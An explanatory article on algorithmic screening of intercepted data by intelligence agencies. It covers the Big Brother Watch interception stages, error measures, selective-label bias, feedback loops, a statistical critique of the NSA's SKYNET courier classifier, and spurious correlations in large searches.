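# Spurious correlations, training-data limits and human review in algorithmic intelligence screening

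## How intelligence agencies screen data by algorithm

In algorithmic screening, software searches a large body of data and flags a few records for people to examine. Intelligence agencies use it because they collect far more calls, messages and images than their staff could review. Analysts examine some of the flagged records and decide whether they mean anything. Most of the public record concerns the National Security Agency (NSA) in the United States and Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) in Britain, which both specialise in intercepted communications.

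Some screening algorithms look only for things a person has listed beforehand, such as a suspect's phone number. Others learn from past cases what a record of interest looks like, which lets an agency search for people it does not yet know about. But past cases are few and seldom typical. An algorithm can therefore pick up a spurious correlation, a statistical link that holds in its training examples but fails, or means something else, in the data it later screens. Analysts who review the results are supposed to catch these mistakes.

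### The path of an intercepted message

The fullest public account of how a message moves through such a system comes from a court. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents about American and British surveillance, and a group of companies, charities and individuals brought cases against the United Kingdom. The European Court of Human Rights, in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), divided bulk interception into four stages:

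1. interception and initial retention of communications;
2. application of selectors to what the agency has retained;
3. examination of the selected material by analysts;
4. retention of data and use of the final product, including sharing it with others.

The court added a caveat that real systems vary, and that the stages may overlap or come in a different order.

An email between two people in different countries will probably cross an undersea cable. Each cable can carry several channels, known as bearers, and about 100,000 bearers make up the global internet. The network splits the email into packets, which may travel over different bearers and through countries with no connection to either person. An agency that taps one of those bearers copies the packets along with everyone else's. Most of the people whose traffic it copies are of no interest to it, and it may filter out some unpromising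 types of traffic straight away.

The next stage applies selectors and is mostly automatic. A selector is an identifier, such as a phone number or email address, used to pick out communications. According to a 2015 report by the British Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, which the court drew on, GCHQ ran two systems. One compared passing traffic with a list of identifiers for known targets and discarded anything that did not match. The other worked on a smaller set of bearers, chosen as the most likely to carry something of value. It used processing rules to discard the least promising material and searched the rest with complex queries, which combine several criteria. The hits went into an index, and analysts could open only the items in it.

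If the sender's address is on the list, GCHQ keeps the email. Otherwise, it keeps the email only if the second system covers the bearer, and then only for a few days while the queries run. Analysts have already influenced the result by adding selectors. The British government told the court that an analyst who added a selector had to record why it was necessary and proportionate, partly from a drop-down menu and partly in free text. Selectors meant for discovering new targets could run for at most three months before a review. GCHQ used many thousands of selectors, and the government argued that requiring a judge to approve each one in advance would severely impair the work.

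Analysts had to record a justification before examining the email, and GCHQ's systems blocked access without one. They sorted the matches from the list of known identifiers by likely value and opened only a very small proportion of them. If an analyst found a message useful, its content could go into an intelligence report, which might be shared with other British or foreign agencies. Selected messages that were no longer needed were deleted automatically, usually within a few months.

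GCHQ did not immediately discard communications data (who contacted whom, when and from where, but not the content of the message) when no query selected them. It could keep them for several months because analysts used them to find unsuspected threats by piecing together small items that looked uninteresting on their own. Analysts could run several thousand queries against such data in a week, often without knowing whose data they were. Pattern-finding algorithms are most useful here because there may be no known identifier to search for.

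The court held that the right to privacy applies at every stage of interception, rejecting the government's argument that interception interfered with privacy in a meaningful way only once a message had been selected for examination. It reasoned that the interference grows with each stage, so safeguards are most needed when an analyst examines the content. It found the British regime in breach because no independent body authorised the interception, warrant applications omitted the categories of selector, and selectors linked to an individual needed no prior internal authorisation. Voorhoof (2021) notes in *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom* that the UK had by then updated its rules through the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. The procedures described above belong to the older regime, and many of the details come from the government's own account of its practice.

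### Four kinds of detector

Detectors differ most in what an agency must have before it can switch them on.

Fixed selectors and rules only work if someone already knows what to look for, such as a particular phone number or any handset that only ever calls one other handset. The system learns nothing from data, and an analyst can see exactly why it flagged a record. However, a phone-number selector misses a target who moves to a new phone and picks up a stranger who takes over the old number. The British rules allowed for this by requiring staff to remove a selector promptly once analysis showed that the intended target was not using it.

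An agency trains a classifier on examples instead of writing a rule. The examples, called training data, are past records labelled by whether they belong to a target. Software reduces each record to features, which are measured properties such as the number of phone masts a handset used in a week or the share of its calls made at night. During training, the software adjusts how much each feature counts until labelled targets tend to score high and the other records low. The finished classifier scores each new record, and the agency flags those above a threshold it chooses. Leaked NSA slides describe a programme of this kind, SKYNET, which scored mobile phone records from Pakistan.

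Labels can come from analysts' everyday work. At the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which interprets satellite and aerial images for the US government, software helps choose the images analysts look at, and their observations go back into the AI systems, according to an official quoted in MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency*. Classifiers are attractive because they can learn from labels without anyone describing a target in words. This is also risky, because training rewards any feature that separates the two labelled groups, even if it has nothing to do with being a target.

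Anomaly detectors need a large sample of ordinary activity but no labelled targets. They build a statistical picture of what is normal and flag whatever departs from it. The Norwegian government, which intervened in the *Big Brother Watch* case, argued that hostile actors change devices and digital identities too fast to follow by identifier, and that agencies need tools to discover "anomalies and relevant signatures". (A signature is a known trace of an attack, so searching for one is closer to applying a fixed rule.) The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs American spy satellites, lists anomaly detection in its own ground and space operations among its uses of AI, as a protection against cyber intrusion. Anomaly detectors can flag harmless people whose behaviour is unusual, such as a night-shift nurse with an odd calling pattern, and can miss a careful spy whose calls look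 ordinary.

Language tools transcribe speech, translate it, identify speakers and sort documents by subject. They need recordings with transcripts, texts with translations, and samples of the voices they are to recognise, all in the languages and dialects spoken on the intercepted lines. Some of these tools select material themselves. NSA researchers quoted in GovCIO Media's *AI Helping to Refine Intelligence Analysis* describe software that would sort a very large pile of documents, a few of them important and others completely irrelevant, before an analyst starts reading. Other tools prepare material for a different detector. A keyword search can search a phone call only after software has transcribed it, and will miss the call if the transcription gets the keyword wrong.

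### Counting the errors

Every detector flags some records that do not belong to targets and misses some that do. Suppose an agency screens 10,000 records, 100 of which belong to targets.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Non-targets | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

Four measures follow from the table.

- The base rate is the share of real targets in the population screened: 100 out of 10,000, or 1%.
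- The miss rate is the share of real targets that get no flag: 20 out of 100, or 20%.
- The false alarm rate is the share of non-targets that do get one: 198 out of 9,900, or 2%.
- Precision is the share of flagged records that are real targets: 80 out of 278, or about 29%.

People easily confuse the false positive rate with precision. In this example the detector flags only 2% of the innocent records, yet about 71% of the flagged records are innocent. An agency that wants to reassure the public will naturally prefer to cite the first figure. Precision also depends on the base rate, and it falls as targets become rarer even if the detector works just as well.

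Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more of the 20 missed targets but also flags more of the 9,702 harmless records; raising it does the reverse. Overall accuracy, the share of all records that the detector classifies correctly, is a poor guide to this trade-off. The detector in the table is 97.8% accurate, but one that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate.

An agency can estimate precision from its daily work if analysts examine a representative sample of what the detector flags and record what they find. The miss rate is much harder to estimate because analysts would have to search unflagged material for targets. A system that immediately discarded every unmatched message, like the GCHQ one, leaves no such material to search, so its miss rate has to be estimated from tests on cases where the agency already knows the answer.

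### What is publicly known of present use

Language processing has the longest public history. In August 2006, the NSA's Human Language Technology office wrote in an internal newsletter, since leaked, that analysts were "drowning in a tsunami of intercept" and that the volume and speed would soon grow almost beyond imagination. *Dealing With a 'Tsunami' of Intercept* presents language technology as a way to help them cope. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, credits the same programme today with automatic speaker identification and translation in more than 90 languages, which allows analysts to sort through millions of intercepted communications and focus on the relevant ones. It gives no error rates for those languages.

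In 2026 the NSA wanted to sort more of its data by machine. *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency's cybersecurity chief expected AI to do "much faster" what now takes days or weeks. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 had ordered the intelligence agencies to speed up their purchases of AI, and *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (ExecutiveBiz, 2026) describes an NSA reorganisation, due to begin that October, that included a new AI centre. The NSA was also negotiating for access to every commercial model on the market, according to *NSA Deputy Director Tim Kosiba Details Agency's Push for Access* (Bennet, 2026), though officials say the models will assist analysts and not replace them. These plans are very little evidence of how well the agency's present tools sort data.

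In a records request to the NSA, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2024) wrote that the agency may be using AI to select new surveillance targets and to process intercepted calls and text. *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* (Privacy International, November 2026) concludes that British agencies can probably use AI to analyse sentiment, map relationships, track and predict movement and identify targets. Privacy International's researchers worked from leaks, procurement notices and public statements. In presenting the longer study behind the article, *The Use and Regulation of AI in UK Intelligence Agencies*, the group acknowledges that it had to fill gaps with assumptions based on what other countries do and what AI tools can do, so its findings are best read as an informed estimate of what British agencies are likely to be doing.

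The evidence from New Zealand is firmer, though on a smaller scale. Brendan Horsley, the country's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, had access to classified material when he reviewed its two agencies. Horsley (2026), in *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence*, found that neither agency let AI make decisions or relied on its outputs to make them. Both used it to speed up slow work, such as sorting "large, complex or unstructured data for further human analysis". His public summary leaves out the technical details and gives no indication of how often the sorting goes wrong.

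Most performance figures for working intelligence systems are secret. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that states have a legitimate need for this secrecy, and it had to judge the British regime on limited information about how it operated. Anyone studying these systems' errors therefore has to use indirect evidence. Leaked documents show real systems, but only in fragments and often years late. Court records are more systematic, though much of what they contain is one party's account of itself. Operators of public screening schemes, such as police face recognition or checks on airline passengers, sometimes publish counts of flags and mistakes, but their data may differ a good deal from intercepted communications. Researchers outside the agencies can interview practitioners, as Babuta, Oswald and Janjeva did for a study that GCHQ commissioned from the Royal United Services Institute,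 a London defence think tank. Outside researchers can also run controlled experiments on classifiers and on the people who review their output, which can establish how a type of error arises but not how often it occurs inside an agency.

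## Where training examples come from and what they leave out

A classifier's score shows only how closely a record resembles the records that somebody has already labelled as targets, because those labels are the only information about targets that the software receives. If the labels leave out a certain kind of spy, the classifier will tend to miss that kind, and if they include harmless people, it will flag more people like them.

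Companies can correct many commercial classifiers by checking them against later outcomes. A lender, for example, finds out within a few years whether a borrower repaid. An intelligence agency may never find out whether a person it ignored was a threat, or whether a person it watched for years was harmless, so mistakes in its labels can last a long time.

### Few confirmed targets

Agencies hold huge amounts of data but few labelled examples. In Breaking Defense's *Big Bad Data*, Todd Myers, who led automation work at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, described the shortage as universal and said it affected even Google.

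The shortage is worst when the targets are people. An agency that wants more labelled pictures of tanks can pay staff to label them, but it can add a confirmed terrorist courier to its data only by catching one or by getting good evidence from an informant or an intercepted conversation. The couriers it catches may also be the careless ones, which would make the confirmed cases unrepresentative as well as few.

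When trained on only a handful of known couriers, the software cannot distinguish habits that couriers in general share from habits that these few happen to share. Testing on so few known targets also gives only a rough idea of how many unknown ones the classifier would miss. Adding millions of records from ordinary people does not solve either problem.

### Labels that record suspicion

An agency can get more labels by accepting weaker evidence, such as a watch-list entry, a mention in an old report or a hit from an earlier screening system, but the labels then record past suspicions.

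*Uncovering Insurance Fraud Conspiracy with Network Learning* (2020) describes this problem in insurance. An older rule-based system had tagged each account as "high risk" or "no observable risk", and the developers of a new classifier took their labels from those tags. They trusted the "high risk" tags. They acknowledged that nobody knew whether the other accounts were honest, but still trained on a random sample of them. A classifier trained this way learns largely to agree with the old rules. Any type of fraud that the rules always missed is among the supposedly honest accounts, where it counts as evidence that similar accounts are honest.

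Grossman (2017), in *The ghost in the machine*, reports the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's finding that predictive policing finds patterns in police records rather than in crime itself. A classifier trained on a watch list will likewise find patterns in whom earlier analysts chose to watch.

### Labels that exist only where someone looked

Even if every label is correct, the labelled cases can mislead, because an agency learns the truth only about people it investigates. In the notation of probability, where the vertical bar means "given":

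P(target | features, investigated) ≠ P(target | features)

A classifier learns from cases the agency has investigated, but the agency needs it to screen everyone else. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels, and their standard example is bail. A risk score is meant to predict whether a defendant would miss a court date or commit another crime if released. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that when a judge detains someone before trial, nobody can observe what that person would have done.

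The two probabilities can be far apart. Suppose an agency looking for couriers' phones investigates every phone that travels a great deal, but investigates a phone with ordinary travel only after an informant's tip.

| | Ordinary travel | Heavy travel |
|---|---|---|
| Phones | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Couriers' phones | 100 | 10 |
| Phones investigated | 50 | 1,000 |
| Couriers found | 20 | 10 |
| P(target given features) | 0.1% | 1% |
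| P(target given features, investigated) | 40% | 1% |

Heavy travellers are ten times as likely to be couriers as ordinary travellers. Yet a classifier trained only on investigated phones would score ordinary travellers 40 times as high as heavy travellers. This is because the ordinary travellers in the training data were often couriers, and the classifier's features don't include the informants' tips that led to their investigation.

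In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) found what looks like the same reversal in hospital data. They trained three models on electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) from patients whom doctors had sent for cardiac catheterisation, an invasive test. The models predicted which patients would receive a stent or bypass within ten days. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random patient who has the outcome above a random one who does not; 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Among tested patients, the AUC was 0.74 to 0.77. Among untested patients, the AUC for serious heart events in the next 30 days was 0.38 to 0.48, so patients with higher scores tended to have fewer events.

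The proposed explanation is that doctors ordered the test for patients with normal-looking ECGs only when something else worried them, such as symptoms or a blood result. A normal-looking ECG could therefore be correlated with disease among tested patients.

The two sets of figures use different outcomes, since nobody had checked the untested patients' arteries, and this could explain some of the drop. Another comparison in the study avoids this problem by using the same outcome for every model. Schubert and colleagues trained models on separate diagnoses in a Chinese dataset and applied them all to the same untested patients. Models trained on forms of heart attack that tend to show on an ECG scored 0.68 to 0.71, while a model trained on unstable angina, which often does not show, scored 0.31.

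The simulation produced a reversal only when two conditions were both present: investigators used information the model lacked, and the model's inputs could not reveal some of the targets. When testing was fully targeted, the reversal began once these hidden cases made up about 35–40% of all positives. Both conditions are plausible in intelligence work, where tips start investigations and careful targets try to look ordinary, but no public data show how often they occur together there.

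The usual fix is to give some labelled cases extra weight until, as a group, they resemble the whole population. In the simulation, this failed when the researchers based the weights on the model's inputs alone, but worked when they used each patient's true probability of being tested, which also depended on information hidden from the model. To do the same, an agency would have to know why it opened each past investigation and how likely it had been to open one in similar cases.

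De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections often fail even when the data include everything the decision-makers saw. One reason is that an agency that never investigates a certain kind of person has no cases of that kind to weight. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) deals with decision-makers, such as judges, who saw information that the data omit. The data then generally support only a range of possible error rates. A single figure requires assuming that the omitted information did not influence which cases were selected and that every kind of case had some chance of selection.

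An agency can avoid training only on investigated cases by treating the rest of the population as innocent. In the table, the classifier would then see 20 labelled couriers among 100,000 ordinary travellers (0.02%) and 10 among 1,000 heavy travellers (1%). It would rank the two groups correctly but make heavy travellers look 50 times as risky, when the true figure is ten. Provided that no innocent person carries a courier label, the general rule is:

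P(labelled | features) = P(labelled | target, features) × P(target | features)

*A recent survey on instance-dependent positive and unlabeled learning* calls the middle term a propensity score. In its example, whether a sick person sees a doctor depends on money and on how bad the symptoms are. In intelligence, the propensity score is how readily the agency identifies targets of a given kind. The classifier learns the product of the two terms, so it cannot distinguish a common kind of target from one the agency is good at catching.

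### Targets who change their behaviour

Training data describe past behaviour, which may since have changed. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) distinguishes natural drift, in which behaviour changes for ordinary reasons, from adversarial drift, in which fraudsters respond to the detection system. For example, a cheaper phone tariff could change a country's calling habits, and members of one network could stop using phones after an arrest.

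Some features stay useful longer than others. The insurance classifier's developers noted that fraudsters could easily change the number of claims they made in a month, so they used links between accounts, such as shared devices, which they expected collaborating fraudsters to find harder to change.

An agency with few new labels may not notice that its classifier has gone out of date. According to research collected in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), an agency without labels can detect only a change in P(features), the overall mix of behaviour. If a few dozen couriers switch from phones to handwritten notes, the statistics for millions of phones barely change. Monitoring can also raise false alarms. In one study the paper cites, every statistical test for drift in working supply-chain models gave a highly significant result, but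 none of the changes mattered in practice.

Late labels are a milder problem than labels that never arrive. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) shows that a delay unrelated to the model or the label makes an accuracy estimate out of date but does not bias it. The estimate becomes biased when the model's decision or the true answer affects which labels anyone sees.

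### Adversaries who plant or avoid patterns

Military and intelligence targets have a reason to deceive the classifier. "If I know your data, I can create ways to fake out your system," Brian Sadler, a scientist at the US Army Research Laboratory, told Breaking Defense. He compared such an attack to putting tape on a stop sign so that a driverless car reads it as a different sign.

To avoid detection, a target needs some idea of which features the classifier uses. A courier who suspects that travel attracts attention, for example, can leave his phone at home. Planting puts false examples into the training data so that the classifier learns the wrong pattern. An agency with very few labelled targets is especially exposed, because if one of seven phones labelled as couriers' were planted, it would make up 14% of the positive examples.

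Comparing several sensors can expose some deceptions, since a decoy tank that fools a camera may not fool radar. Phone records alone can't be cross-checked this way. Deborah Frincke, then the NSA's research director, warned that a smart adversary was probably scrutinising the agency's work. None of the officials in the article described an intelligence classifier that an adversary had corrupted, so the public evidence suggests that such corruption is possible but doesn't show how common it is.

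### Flags that become labels

Analysts' reactions to flagged records can supply the next round of labels. Frincke described an NSA system in which analysts gave each finding a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The model learned from their answers and, in her account, "over time, it becomes very strong." This can improve how the model handles the kinds of record it already flags, but the feedback leaves out targets that analysts never see because the model didn't flag them.

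Card fraud detection has a similar loop with an extra source of correction. In the design described in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018), the system raises a small, fixed number of alerts each day, and investigators label each one. One classifier trains on these recent labels, and its score is combined with that of a second classifier, which uses labels that arrive later. Banks get the later labels because missed fraud eventually comes to light, as *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) points out. Intelligence agencies have no equivalent of customer reports to reveal the couriers they missed.

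*Prisoners of Their Own Devices* focuses more on the transactions that a system does flag. If a bank treats a flagged transaction as fraud and nobody checks it, any false alarm enters the next training set as a confirmed case. The intelligence equivalent would be a person who stays on a watch list because no analyst could rule them out.

Small differences in training data can grow over repeated rounds. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but police record slightly more in one. A system that learns from recorded crime sends more officers there, they record more crime, and the new data seems to confirm the choice. Ensign and Friedler (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, prove with a mathematical model that such a system can keep sending police to the same neighbourhoods whatever the true crime rate. Including crimes reported by residents weakens the loop but does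 not remove it. Changing the system's inputs can remove the loop and let the system learn the true rate.

In intelligence, tips from informants or foreign agencies could serve the same purpose as residents' reports. Analysts could also examine a random sample of unflagged records, but this takes a lot of work when targets are rare. If one record in 100,000 belongs to a target, a random audit of 10,000 records will usually find none. Analysts would also have to examine the communications of people nobody suspects, and the European Court of Human Rights considered safeguards most necessary at the examination stage.

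The loop affects testing as well as training. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, says the main difficulty is that the data available for judging a new system come from the decision process the system is supposed to improve.

### SKYNET's seven couriers

Most of these problems appear in *SKYNET* (2012), a set of 20 top-secret slides in which an NSA team describes its search for al-Qaeda couriers in Pakistani phone records. The Intercept, a news site, published the slides in May 2015.

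The team had records for about 55 million selectors that had appeared in Pakistan and had stayed within Afghanistan and Pakistan. It used the records to calculate 80 features describing how each phone travelled and made calls. It wanted to find unknown people who used their phones as couriers did, without tracing calls from known suspects.

The team had seven pairs of identifiers as positive examples, each a phone number and the subscriber number stored on a SIM card. The slides label them "AQSL", almost certainly short for al-Qaeda senior leadership. The team drew 100,000 selectors at random as negative examples and assumed that none was a target.

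The team first tried a centroid method, which averages the features of the known couriers and ranks other phones by how close they are to that average. In early tests, this gave an equal error rate (the error rate at the threshold where the miss rate equals the false alarm rate) of 10–20%. It did much worse when the team restricted the comparison to phones that had stayed in the region and did not belong to the United States or its closest intelligence partners. The early comparison may have included many phones that were easy to tell apart from a local courier's.

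A random forest did far better. This method builds many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the features, and combines their votes into a score. The team tested it by holding out each of the seven courier pairs in turn, training the forest on the other six and the random selectors, and checking whether it could find the missing pair.

| Method | False alarm rate at 50% miss rate | Mean reciprocal rank | "Tasked" in top 100 | "Tasked" in top 500 |
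|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 1/23,000 | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| Centroid, all features | 20% | 1/18,000 | – | – |
| Random forest, seven couriers | 0.18% | 1/9.9 | 1 | 5 |
| Random forest, couriers plus selectors from reports | 0.008% | 1/14 | 6 | 21 |

The team chose the threshold at which the random forest would miss 50% of the known couriers, then counted how many of the 100,000 random selectors scored above it. About 180 did, or 0.18%. At that rate, the forest would flag about 99,000 of 55 million phones.

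Seven couriers are too few to estimate with any precision how many others the same threshold would miss. Half of seven is not a whole number, so the nearest possible results are three or four misses. The exact 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate runs from about 10% to 82% with three misses, and from about 18% to 90% with four. Both intervals assume that the seven pairs are independent and typical of all couriers. The slides count phone pairs, so if one man used two of them, the random forest could have been trained on one and tested on the other.

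The random negatives are a minor problem by comparison. If 1,000 of the 55 million selectors belonged to couriers, a random sample of 100,000 would contain about two of them, too few wrong labels to affect training much. If the forest flagged those two phones in the test, the team would have counted two correct flags as false alarms, making the result look slightly worse than it was.

### More couriers from old reports

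To get more positive examples, the team searched Anchory, a store of NSA reports, for reports from a particular office that contained the word "courier". It extracted the selectors, removed numbers that were not mobiles, and kept the remaining selectors that had "interesting" travel patterns. After the team added these to the training data, the false alarm rate fell from 0.18% to 0.008%, or about eight of the 100,000 random selectors.

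A selector in a report about couriers may belong to a courier, a relative or someone the analyst mentioned only to rule him out. The travel filter may have removed some of the non-couriers, but it created a risk of circularity because the classifier also used travel as a feature. If the team included the new selectors in the test, part of the improvement was circular, because the team had chosen phones for their travel and then checked whether a travel-sensitive classifier could find them. If the team tested only on the original seven, the improvement is stronger evidence that the classifier got better at finding couriers. Even then, the new examples would have made it more likely to flag unusual travellers and less likely to flag couriers who stayed near home. It is unclear from the slides which test the team ran.

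One measure, mean reciprocal rank, got worse, falling from 1/9.9 to 1/14, or from about 0.10 to 0.07. It is the average of 1 divided by each held-out courier's place in the ranking, so a higher value is better.

If both averages cover the original seven, the fall is compatible with the lower false alarm rate. The first forest must have ranked at least one courier very near the top, while the middle of the group ranked behind about 180 random selectors. The extra examples moved the middle up to about eighth place, but one or more of the top-ranked couriers dropped. A single courier dropping from second to fourth would account for the whole fall in the average, so the fall is weak evidence that the new classifier was worse. The improvement in the false alarm rate depends on the same few phones. The team's closing slide lists the 0.008% false alarm rate beside a mean reciprocal rank of "~1/10",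 which belongs to the earlier classifier.

The team also ran its classifiers on all 55 million selectors and counted how many of the top scorers were "tasked", meaning that the NSA was already collecting their communications. With the enlarged training set, 21 of the top 500 were tasked, compared with the 0.64 expected from random guessing. The team wrote that this led it "to believe that we're on the right track".

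A 33-fold improvement is unlikely to be luck, but it measures agreement with the NSA's earlier suspicions. The agency could have tasked those phones for reasons unrelated to couriers, or by mistake. The highest-scoring phone that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, an Al Jazeera journalist. The reports that supplied the extra training examples may also have concerned phones that were already tasked. If the team left those phones in the list, some of the 21 may have been examples the forest was trained on. The agency cannot tell from the count whether the other 479 were undiscovered couriers or innocent people.

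### Patrick Ball's criticism and the replies

Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, criticized the work in 2016. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* quoted him as saying that there were very few known terrorists to train and test on, and that if the NSA had tested the model on its training records, its assessment was worthless. He told SC Magazine that random forests were a good algorithm, but that the training data were insufficient and unrepresentative and the validation was inadequate.

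His criticism applied only if the team had tested the model on records used to train it, which was not the case for the couriers. The NSA team held each pair out of training before trying to find it, as Popular Science itself described. It is less clear whether the team reused the random selectors. It trained the forest on 100,000 of them and also reported results on "100k Test Selectors", without explaining whether these were the same phones. If they were, the forest may have classified some phones correctly only because it had been trained on them with the label "innocent", and the reported false alarm rate would be too low. An easy precaution with random forests is to score each phone using only the trees that were not trained on it, but the slides do not mention any such step.

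Ball's broader complaint is more convincing. Holding out one of seven couriers tests whether he resembles the other six, which is of limited use if the agency found all seven in the same way. *Cross-validation is insufficient for model validation* (2019), from Australia's defence research agency, DST Group, makes the general point that repeatedly splitting a dataset into training and test parts does not replace checks on the quality of the data. The SKYNET team was fairly cautious, calling its results preliminary and describing the tasked phones as "hopefully indicative" of good performance.

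The main reply to the critics concerned how the NSA used the scores. Jim Treinen, a security researcher at the company ProtectWise, shared the worry about the small training set but told SC Magazine that the algorithm was more likely to have an advisory role, with human analysts making the final decisions. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* also called it unlikely that SKYNET selected targets alone, and credited the journalist Martin Robbins with questioning whether its output had informed targeting at all. No public evidence shows that the United States based drone strikes on the scores. The slides also don't show whether the NSA improved the system after 2012, abandoned it or ever used it regularly.

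## How spurious patterns arise

A classifier trained to find couriers might learn that couriers travel a lot, that many of them use the same phone company, or that their records carry timestamps in an unusual format. Each pattern could be real in the training data and still mislead the agency when it screens new records. Such patterns come from chance, from circumstances that couriers share with innocent people, and from how the data were collected or labelled.

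### What counts as spurious

In statistics, a correlation between two things is spurious if neither causes the other. They either vary together by chance or share a cause. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, give the example of tides and moonlight. The phase of the moon affects both, so someone could predict the tide fairly well from the brightness of the night, even though changing the tide would not change the light. This correlation is spurious by the statistical definition, but it is stable and useful.

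An agency looking for couriers would find such a pattern useful. It also has little opportunity to test for causes, since it would have to change people's behaviour and observe the results. Machine-learning researchers have the same difficulty because they usually work with fixed datasets. Bell and Wang reviewed 65 works on spurious correlations and found that researchers tend to judge a correlation by its relevance, generalizability, human-likeness and harmfulness instead.

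The tests can give different results for the same pattern. Suppose a militant network recruits most of its couriers in one remote valley, so a phone from the valley is much more likely than average to belong to a courier.

| Test | What it requires of a pattern | Verdict on the valley pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | It bears on the task | Unclear: living in the valley is no part of a courier's work, but it is where the network recruits |
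| Generalizability | It holds in new data | Passes until the network recruits elsewhere |
| Human-likeness | A person doing the task would use it | Passes: an analyst who knew about the recruiting would look there first |
| Harmfulness | Relying on it does not cause social or ethical harm | Fails: it exposes thousands of innocent residents to surveillance |

Bell and Wang describe a similar conflict in software that detects abusive posts. Online abuse often mentions minority groups, so the correlation between those mentions and abuse is real and stable, but a classifier that relies on it will penalise harmless posts containing the word "gay" or "lesbian". By contrast, in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, 95% of the people with blond hair are women, and classifiers trained to recognise hair colour tend to use gender as a clue. Gender is irrelevant to the task, but Bell and Wang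 think this mistake is unlikely to do much harm.

Generalizability is the most useful test for an agency, but no pattern holds in every imaginable dataset, so the agency has to decide whether the classifier must work on next month's phones in the same region or on phones in another country. Human-likeness is a less useful test, because one reason to build a classifier is to find things that analysts would miss.

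In screening, a correlation is spurious if it fails or misleads in the data the agency later screens. It becomes a shortcut once a classifier has learned to rely on it. The valley pattern could therefore be sound this year and spurious the next. The objection that it harms innocent residents applies in both years, and better statistics would not resolve it.

### Coincidences in large searches

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government started Total Information Awareness, a programme meant to search credit-card receipts, hotel records, travel data and much else for signs of terrorism. Congress eventually ended it. *Mining of Massive Datasets*, by Leskovec, Rajaraman and Ullman, uses the programme to introduce a statistical problem that would remain even if nobody objected to the loss of privacy.

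In their example, investigators believe that plotters meet in hotels, so they look for any two people who stayed at the same hotel on each of two different days. They have 1,000 days of records covering a billion people. Everyone visits a hotel one day in 100 and picks one of 100,000 hotels at random. There are no plotters. The number of suspicious pairs follows in six steps:

1. On a given day, the chance that two particular people both visit a hotel is 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 10,000.
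2. The chance that they also choose the same hotel is 1/10,000 × 1/100,000, or 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion).
3. The chance that this happens on two particular days is 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻¹⁸. The hotel can be different on the second day.
4. A billion people form about (10⁹)² / 2 = 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs.
5. A thousand days form about 1,000² / 2 = 5 × 10⁵ pairs.
6. The expected number of matches is 5 × 10¹⁷ × 5 × 10⁵ × 10⁻¹⁸ = 250,000.

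Each coincidence is extremely unlikely, but there are so many possible coincidences that a quarter of a million occur. If the data also contained ten real pairs of plotters, about one suspicious pair in 25,000 would be real, and the police would have to investigate half a million innocent people to find them.

Leskovec and colleagues draw from this a rule they call Bonferroni's principle. Before searching, an investigator should calculate how many matches would turn up if the data were random. If that number is much larger than the number of real cases, almost everything the search finds will be a coincidence. Two of the book's exercises vary the example to show what makes the problem better or worse.

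| Search | Matches expected by chance |
|---|---|
| Same hotel on two days, 1,000 days of records | 250,000 |
| Same hotel on two days, 2,000 days of records | 1,000,000 |
| Same hotel on three days, 1,000 days of records | about 0.08 |

Doubling the days of records collected quadruples the number of coincidental matches. Requiring a third meeting eliminates almost all of them, but it also misses any plotters who met only twice.

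The calculation underestimates innocent matches because people do not choose hotels at random. If one person in 100 always travelled with a spouse, the data would contain five million couples, each sharing a hotel on about ten of the 1,000 days. The three-day search would flag nearly all of them. Bonferroni's principle is therefore only a rough minimum requirement, and a search that meets it can still produce mostly innocent matches.

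Similar arithmetic applies when a classifier searches through features. Suppose an agency has seven labelled couriers and measures features unrelated to being a courier. Each courier has an even chance of being above the median for all phones on any one feature, so the chance that all seven are above it is 1/2⁷, or 1 in 128. With 80 independent features, there is a 47% chance that all seven will be above the median on at least one, which would then look like a sign of being a courier. With 10,000 features, this would happen on about 78 of them on average.

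The 47% figure is only a rough guide to SKYNET's risk, because many of its 80 features probably overlapped. Accidental patterns become more common with more features, but quickly become rarer with more couriers. The chance that 50 couriers would all be above the median on a given irrelevant feature is less than one in a quadrillion. Testing the pattern on new couriers would also expose the mistake, since only about half of them would fit it.

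### Patterns that must exist

Calude and Longo (2016), in *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data*, prove that any sufficiently large dataset must contain regularities, whatever it describes. They call a correlation spurious if it appears in randomly generated data, a much stricter definition than the four tests above.

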